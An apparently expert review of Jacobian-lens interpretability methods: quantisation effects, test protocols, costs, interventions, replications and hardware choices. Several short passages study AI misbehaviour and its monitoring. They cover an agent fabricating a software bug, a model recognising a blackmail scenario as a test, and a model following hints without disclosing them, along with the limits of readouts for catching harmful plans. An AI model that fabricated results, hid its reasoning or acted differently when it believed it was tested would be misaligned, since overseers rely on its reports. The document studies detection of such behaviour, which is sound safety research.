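Results for other kinds of explanation are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that the attributions language models give when asked became less faithful on average after quantisation, especially in smaller models. In image classifiers, *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) found that the highlighted regions still identified what drove the prediction, even at 4 bits. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes research on the internal workings of quantised language models as preliminary and fragmented.

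How a developer makes the 4-bit version may matter as much as the format. Some developers train the quantised model to match the original's output probabilities. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, found that this can make an NVFP4 model's internal activations less similar to the original's, because many different activations lead to nearly the same output. A Jacobian finding may therefore transfer less well to such a model, even if its benchmark scores nearly match the original's.

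### Errors from the backward pass

A difference between two lenses can also come from the arithmetic of the backward pass. Lu and Ni found this with Qwen3 8B. In one set of 512 prompts, bf16 arithmetic greatly enlarged the early-layer gradients of three or four sequences. In the four sequences they examined, the error in the residual-stream gradient was 2 to 13 percent of the gradient's size at the last layer and 14 to 117 times its size near the input.

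A lens fit averages gradients of this kind, so a handful of bad prompts could dominate the early layers. If they affected only one of the two fits, the difference between them would look like a quantisation shift. Running the lower half of the backward pass in float32 cut the error near the input to about 2 percent of its former value. No such cases appeared in another set of 512 prompts or in OLMo 2 7B, so a short trial can easily miss the problem. Recording the size of each prompt's matrix and recomputing the largest ones in float32 would reveal the problem.

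### A test protocol

The following steps compare a quantised model with its original for either a single-prompt Jacobian or a lens.

1. **Change only the weights.** Use the same prompts, token positions, target layer, attention code and arithmetic for both models. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026), a study of attention heads, compared 4-bit weights and float16 arithmetic with a bf16 baseline, and notes that this doesn't isolate the effect of rounding the weights. The simplest solution is to load the converted 4-bit weights into the program that runs the original.
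2. **Measure the noise.** For a lens, divide the prompts into halves A and B and fit both models on each. The difference between the original's two halves is the noise, and the difference between the two models on the same half is the shift. For a single prompt, run the original again with different GPU kernels. Lu and Ni found that this changed Qwen3 8B's predictions by about 0.2 nats per sequence, far less than the 29.7 nats from 4-bit rounding.
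3. **Compare the top words.** Apply both lenses to new text and count how many of the ten highest-ranked words they share at each layer. Using each lens on each model's activations gives four combinations, which separate a change in the lens from a change in the activations.
4. **Compare subspaces.** Choose k at a large gap in the original's gains. Put the top k output directions of the two models into matrices U and Û. The singular values of UᵀÛ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Repeat this for the input directions.
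5. **Intervene in both models.** Add or remove the same direction in each, and compare the effects on the output with those of a random direction of equal size.

These comparisons should use the same directions in every run. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* uses the same 32 random directions for every checkpoint, so that no apparent change between checkpoints can come from a change of directions.

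The intervention is the most important step for a claim about how the model works, because word lists and angles can agree even if a direction has lost its effect, or differ without affecting the output. The type of intervention also matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which components to protect from 3-bit rounding. Scores based on setting activations to zero predicted how well the quantised model performed (correlation 0.73), but scores based on replacing activations with those from another prompt did not (0.23). Nine data points are weak evidence, but they are a good reason to test the same intervention that the final claim relies on.

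If the shift is larger than the noise, raising the precision of selected layers can show where it comes from. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) raises one or more layers from 4 to 8 bits and measures how much of the lost performance returns. The same experiment works with a Jacobian by measuring how far it moves back towards the unquantised model's Jacobian.

### When the original does not fit in memory

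The original model's weights can stay on disk if the program processes one layer at a time. With activation checkpointing, the program loads each layer only once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, provided that all rows of the gradient go through the backward pass together. For Inkling, all 6,144 rows for a 128-token prompt take 9.7 GB in bf16.

Each prompt then requires reading the 1,950 GB of weights twice. At an assumed 10 GB per second, this takes about 390 seconds, less than the 526 seconds that the NVFP4 fit took per prompt. The arithmetic adds to this time, but several prompts can share each read. A comparison on ten or twenty prompts is therefore realistic, even if a full 16-bit fit is not. Computing only the directions for a few dozen important words would reduce the arithmetic.

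An 8-bit version is a useful substitute when this is too slow. Inkling would need about 975 GB at 8 bits, which just fits on eight H200s. In Duan's study, 98 to 99 percent of features survived at 8 bits, and the lens scores in *Silent Alarm* hardly changed. Close agreement between the 4-bit and 8-bit results would be encouraging, but both could still differ from the original in the same way.

Testing a smaller model from the same family, quantised with the same recipe, gives weaker evidence. If none of these comparisons is possible, researchers should describe the finding as a result about the quantised model and specify the exact weight file.

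## Deciding whether an analysis without retraining is enough

An analysis can be computed correctly and hold for both the original and the quantised model without answering the question it was meant to answer. People often choose Jacobian methods because they work "without retraining", but methods that fit this description differ greatly in the resources they need and the results they give.

### Four meanings of "without retraining"

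| What gets fitted | Examples | What the method needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Logit lens, Jacobian of one prompt, activation patching | The prompt in question | Words, a matrix or a measured effect for that prompt |
| An average | Jacobian lens | 10 to 1,000 ordinary prompts | Scores for single tokens on any prompt |
| A separate map or network, with the model frozen | Tuned lens, sparse autoencoders, transcoders | Much more text, and a training objective | Predictions of the output, or features that still need labels |
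| The model's own weights | Fine-tuning | Training examples and weight gradients | A different model |

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. The tuned lens trains a linear map and a bias for each layer to match the model's final prediction. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate a feed-forward block using features that are rarely active.

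The purpose of a fit can matter more than whether it uses gradient descent. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also describe a template lens, which averages the activations just before a word and corrects for how activations vary in general. It uses no gradient descent, but like the tuned lens, it is designed to find whatever predicts the output, and both sometimes give the final answer too early.

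Researchers can answer questions about training by changing the weights. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, the trained model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Removing the lens directions for 176 related words raised the score to 0.22. The lens helped explain the drop, but the researchers had to train the model to produce it.

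### What a sparse autoencoder costs

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, cites the Gemma Scope project, which identified the cost of training full sets of sparse autoencoders as a barrier outside large laboratories. The article gives no figure, so the table gives an estimate for a model with 27 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 5,120, assuming 400 TFLOP/s, 1 billion tokens of training text and 81,920 features per layer.

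| | Jacobian lens, 100 prompts | Autoencoder for one layer | Autoencoders for all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 12,800 tokens | 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens |
| Running the model | 2.5 hours | 38 hours | 38 hours |
| Training | None | 3.5 hours | 9 days |
| Activations, if stored | None | 10 TB | 655 TB |

Training the autoencoder uses about 78,000 times as much text as fitting the lens, but for one layer it takes only about 17 times as long. Fitting a lens on 1,000 prompts would take 25 hours, so the difference in computing time can be modest. The lens saves more work in interpretation, because each of its directions belongs to a vocabulary entry, whereas someone has to work out what each autoencoder feature means. If another group has already published good autoencoders for the model, only that interpretation remains to be done.

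This work lets an autoencoder find concepts that have no single-token name and features unrelated to anything the model might say. Gurnee and colleagues compared the tools by giving them to an automated auditor, a language model that investigates another model's behaviour. The auditor did slightly better with the Jacobian lens than with a sparse autoencoder in four of six cases, and worse in one. The correct answers came from a third tool, a network trained to describe activations in sentences, so the comparison partly measures agreement with that tool.

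The two methods can also be used together. One autoencoder feature was most active on technical prose, which suggested that it represented scientific writing. But its lens readout was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and suppressing the feature reduced the number of runs in which the model identified a blackmail scenario as a test from 28 to 10 out of 50.

### Interventions on Claude

A readout that lists the right word may only reflect a correlation. An intervention tests whether the model uses the direction. To swap two concepts in an activation h, put their lens directions into the columns of a matrix V and compute

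$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\,(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

Here V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of the two directions in h. If the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 1, 7) becomes (1, 3, 7). Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step questions. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer implied by the swap in 54 percent of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70 percent.

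Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first works out the animal and then uses it to get the answer. If the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

The researchers also built directions for the hidden concepts from average activations. They split each direction into a part made of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they kept the lens part at its original value. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses, because the original directions were built without the lens.

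The Jacobian lens also recovered known intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six of the paper's prompt sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step facts and word associations, but larger on the other four sets, which included poetry and arithmetic. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses.

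The swaps often failed in a test with countries, months, animals and number words. The ordinary swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials and a swap of double strength in 101, with number words doing worst. All these results come from Anthropic's closed models, so outsiders can test the method only on other models.

### A partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic invited *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* and shared a draft in advance, so the reviewer and two colleagues could try the experiments on an open model.

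| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated, with readouts and interventions |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but the reviewer counts it as a success |
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Two-step facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
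| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step facts matters most, because it lacks the pattern that ruled out the simpler explanation in Claude. The review suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. For poetry and arithmetic, it suggests mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model. These explanations are plausible but unconfirmed. Counting the word associations as a success also relied partly on inspecting the examples by hand.

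Twenty-five prompts were enough for the multilingual and spelling experiments. Even the one-prompt lens in Anthropic's tests was "pretty respectable", according to the review. Repeating the failed experiments with 100 prompts would show whether noise in the lens caused the failures, and would take about 2.5 hours of fitting by the earlier estimate.

The reviewer's team also tested whether the Chinese "what does it mean" tokens affect how Qwen handles ambiguous sentences. When they subtracted the tokens' lens directions while Qwen answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead of recognising the pun. The effect appeared across puns, rhymes and wordplay, but the team had selected the six prompts because the tokens were prominent in them. The reviewer calls the results preliminary.

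### The failures on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in an independent test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium. The test used 60 new prompts and measured how each lens ranked the model's most probable next token, with lower ranks being better. On the small model, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. The tester counts one of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium as a win for the Jacobian lens, but the ranks reported for that layer are 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, which slightly favour the logit lens.

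A coding error is an unlikely explanation. Setting the lens matrix to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and finite differences in float64 agreed with the Jacobian to within 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. The tester then tried several changes on GPT-2 small:

| Change | Outcome for the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|
| 150 fitting sequences instead of 30 | Still behind at every layer |
| Removing a bias that favours common tokens | Both lenses got worse, and it stayed behind at every layer |
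| Keeping only the largest 1 percent of matrix entries | Ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but with only nine different top tokens, all filler |
| Leaving out the first 32 positions | Average rank in early layers improved from 8,320 to 408, but still behind at every layer |

The apparent improvement in the third row shows that rank scores can mislead. A lens can score well by always predicting commas and other common tokens, so it's important to read the words it predicts as well as the score. The last row shows that early positions can matter a great deal in one model, though leaving them out made little difference in Anthropic's tests.

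Much of the GPT-2 result counts less against the lens than it seems to, because the lens isn't meant to match the next token. Gurnee and colleagues report that on Sonnet 4.5, too, it was the worst of their three lenses at matching the next token, but the best at recovering intermediate concepts. A poor next-token score therefore doesn't show whether a lens is useful.

This reply is weaker for the tester's other measurement, which looked at the five following tokens. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave these tokens log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, although it includes effects on later positions and so might be expected to do better. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 nats for the nearest token to about 7 for the furthest. Still, predicting which words will follow differs from listing concepts the model could use. A test with known intermediate concepts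 would be more direct, but GPT-2 may answer too few two-step questions correctly to make one possible.

### Adding the identity matrix

A separate set of measurements on GPT-2 medium found the same weakness and a partial repair. A few directions in the lens matrix had about ten times the gain of the path that carries the residual stream forward unchanged, and these directions favoured grammar and punctuation. The repair adds a multiple of the identity matrix:

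$$J_\lambda = J + \lambda I$$

For example, suppose J multiplies the first component of an activation by 10 and the second by 1. It turns the activation (1, 5) into (10, 5), so the first component dominates. With λ = 5 the result is (15, 30), and the second component dominates, as it did in the original activation.

Next-token agreement improved at every layer as λ increased. At layer 12 it reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. Most of this improvement is expected, because when λ is very large, J makes almost no difference and the final normalisation cancels the factor λ, so the repaired lens approaches the logit lens. Only the improvement above 0.275 suggests that the Jacobian contributes something useful.

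That evidence is weak, because the gain of 0.019 comes from one layer of one small model and some comparisons in the same work used only 32 samples. Anyone who tries the repair should choose λ on one set of prompts and test it on another. The test should include known intermediate concepts, because the repair could improve next-token agreement but recover those concepts less well, as the tuned lens does.

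### Are small, old models a fair test?

Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and left open whether smaller ones have a similar set of readable concepts. But the lens can still be useful on small models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters by adding lens directions for 300 words to their activations. In 18 models, between 92 and 100 percent of the words became the top prediction among 1,500 candidates. In the other, Qwen3 8B, the figure was 52 percent halfway through the model but 98.7 percent in a later layer.

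The smallest of these models is only slightly larger than GPT-2 medium. The steering test is easier to pass than Anthropic's swaps, though, because the lens defines a word's direction by how strongly it tends to make the model produce that word. Passing it doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it reasons.

Small models also give some useful readouts. *J-Space* used a published lens for Gemma 3 4B on "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". That lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 of 34, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* reports success on all six of its readout tests with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, but it includes no interventions.

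How well the logit lens works also depends on the model. It works unusually well on GPT-2, which makes it a hard baseline to beat there. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it fails entirely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The GPT-2 tests are therefore a poor basis for predicting what will happen on a 27B model, which is a good reason to check the lens on each new model.

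### A pre-registered detector test

A lens could be useful for suggesting ideas but still be a poor detector. In a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a reader describes a test of a lens as a detector, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. The test used Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen 2.5 7B and a model that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. The reader knew which responses involved a hint, so they could score the detector.

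The lens scored 0.746 on new data. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. As a control, the reader ran the lens on prompts without hints but kept the labels from the matching hinted prompts. The lens scored 0.591 on this control, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659.

The comment describes the control result as chance and concludes that the lens did not show hidden behaviour where there was none. If chance is 0.5, as it is for most scores of this kind, the whole interval lies slightly above it. Some of the detector's score may therefore come from differences between the prompts that are unrelated to the hints.

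The commenter also reports that the signal remained without the model's written reasoning. The score was 0.620, compared with 0.59 after removing a random passage of the same length. Both scores are close to the control score, though, so there may not have been much signal left. The test supports the review's advice to treat lens readouts as ideas to investigate, but it doesn't yet justify using a lens where a word count would be enough.

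### When a readout is not enough

A model may be using a concept even if the word for it doesn't appear in a lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a text whose lines were of similar length. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked line length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the numbers' lens directions didn't change the line breaks either. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. They therefore don't claim that monitoring these readouts would catch every harmful plan.

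The lens can also miss concepts whose names span several tokens. In tests on 126 two-step questions, it recovered fewer concepts as their names became longer. The template lens worked about equally well at all lengths, but it needs a fixed list of words and a few hundred short passages for each. With 12,700 words, 300 passages per word and 100 tokens per passage, running a 27B model on the passages would take about 14 hours at 400 TFLOP/s, not counting the time to write them.

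Most published lenses have the same 128-token limit as the Inkling lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest Jacobians are concentrated on a small share of position pairs, especially those where the source and target positions are the same. Same-position pairs make up less than 2 percent of the pairs in a 128-token prompt. Fitting on longer prompts adds longer distances, but averaging could still hide a rare long-distance effect. For a long document, the best check is to place a known concept at the relevant distance and see whether the lens recovers it.

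An average can also hide differences between contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each, a compromise between one matrix for all prompts and one for every prompt. This averages each matrix over fewer positions and, for a 27B model, increases the size of a full lens from about 7 GB to 54 GB.

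A lens matrix only roughly predicts the effects of large changes to an activation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, the predicted and measured effects of steering on other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the words were shuffled. So the linear prediction is useful for ranking likely side effects, but you have to run the modified model to know its actual output.

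Testing a claim about how the model reaches an answer requires an intervention with its own controls. One control is to swap the answer directly, which shows whether the supposed intermediate step adds anything. Another is the comparison with a random direction, recommended earlier for quantised models. The review also describes a problem specific to sampled text. If removing "fake" makes a model stop saying that a scenario is fake, its later behaviour may change because that sentence is missing from the text. Measuring the next token before the model writes anything avoids this problem.

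### Who can run these methods

Fitting a lens requires the weights, the residual stream and a backward pass. An interface that returns only text or word probabilities provides none of these, so outsiders can't fit a lens on a closed model. They also can't use a lens from an open model instead. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* argues that lens directions in different models agree approximately after a rotation, but finding the rotation requires access to both models.

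Someone may already have fitted a lens for an open model. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced lenses for 12 models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS, on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal features. According to *J-Space*, Neuronpedia has also published downloadable lenses for dozens of models. The configuration file for its Gemma 3 4B lens lists the text source, the fitting command and the number of passages (616).

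Other files need closer inspection. Two collections are called *jspace lenses*. One covers five models, including Gemma 4 E4B and 12B, and records the exact revision of each model, which users should load. The other has a lens for Llama 3.1 8B made with 32 random probes on each of 1,000 prompts. By the earlier formula, its error would be at least 36 percent of the matrix even with fresh probes for every prompt, so a row-by-row fit is better if one exists. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides full matrices for 16 layers of the final model.

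### Choosing with the hardware available

The same order of work suits any budget:

1. Write down the claim and a result that would contradict it.
2. If it concerns only which tokens influenced one prediction, use a single backward pass and then change those tokens.
3. If it concerns an unspoken concept, try the logit lens first, because it requires no fitting, and then the Jacobian lens.
4. Test the lens on prompts with known intermediate concepts that the model can answer, and on similar prompts without those concepts.
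5. For a claim about mechanism, swap or remove the direction and include the controls described above.
6. Consider a sparse autoencoder if the lens fails step 4 or the concept has no short name. Change the model's weights only if the question is about training, or if a detector needs a model with known hidden behaviour for testing.

The hardware then determines the model and how thorough the checks can be.

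| | One 24 GB GPU | One 80 GB GPU | Eight 141 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4B to 8B in 16 bits | 27B in 16 bits, or 70B in 4 bits | 70B to 405B in 16 bits, or about 1 trillion in 4 bits |
| Method | Published lens, or a new one from 100 prompts | New lens from 25 prompts, then 100 | New lens, with the prompts in two halves |
| Extra check | Comparison with the logit lens at every layer | 8-bit comparison for a 70B model | 16-bit comparison for any 4-bit model |

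With 24 GB of memory, an 8B model in 16 bits takes up 16 GB and leaves room to fit a lens. At an assumed 50 TFLOP/s, fitting on 100 prompts takes about 1.5 hours for a 4B model and 5 hours for an 8B one. There is no room for a 27B model in 16 bits, which takes up 54 GB, but there is for a version quantised to about 4.5 bits per weight, which takes up 15 GB. The smaller model in 16 bits is a better choice unless the question is specifically about the larger one. A published lens saves the fitting time but still has to pass step 4.

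An 80 GB GPU can hold Qwen 3.6 27B in 16 bits, so its owner can repeat the review's experiments without quantising the model. The first 25 prompts take about 37 minutes at 400 TFLOP/s. If two lenses fitted on different prompts give different top words, it makes sense to continue to 100 prompts. For a 70B model in 4 bits, it helps to keep the averaged matrices in system memory, because they would take up about half of the free GPU memory. The 8-bit version takes up about 70 GB, which leaves enough space to compare a few important directions on short prompts, but not to fit a full lens comfortably.

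An eight-GPU node can hold a 70B model in both 16 and 4 bits, so the quantisation shift can be measured directly. This is the best choice for a result that others will rely on. A 405B model takes 810 GB in 16 bits, leaving about 300 GB for everything else. At 400 TFLOP/s for the whole node, 25 prompts take 29 hours. The Inkling run reached less than a third of that speed, so a short timing run should come first. For a model with nearly a trillion parameters, only the 4-bit version leaves room for a fit. Anyone making claims about the original model should first compare a few directions with the 16-bit weights, loaded from disk one layer at a time.
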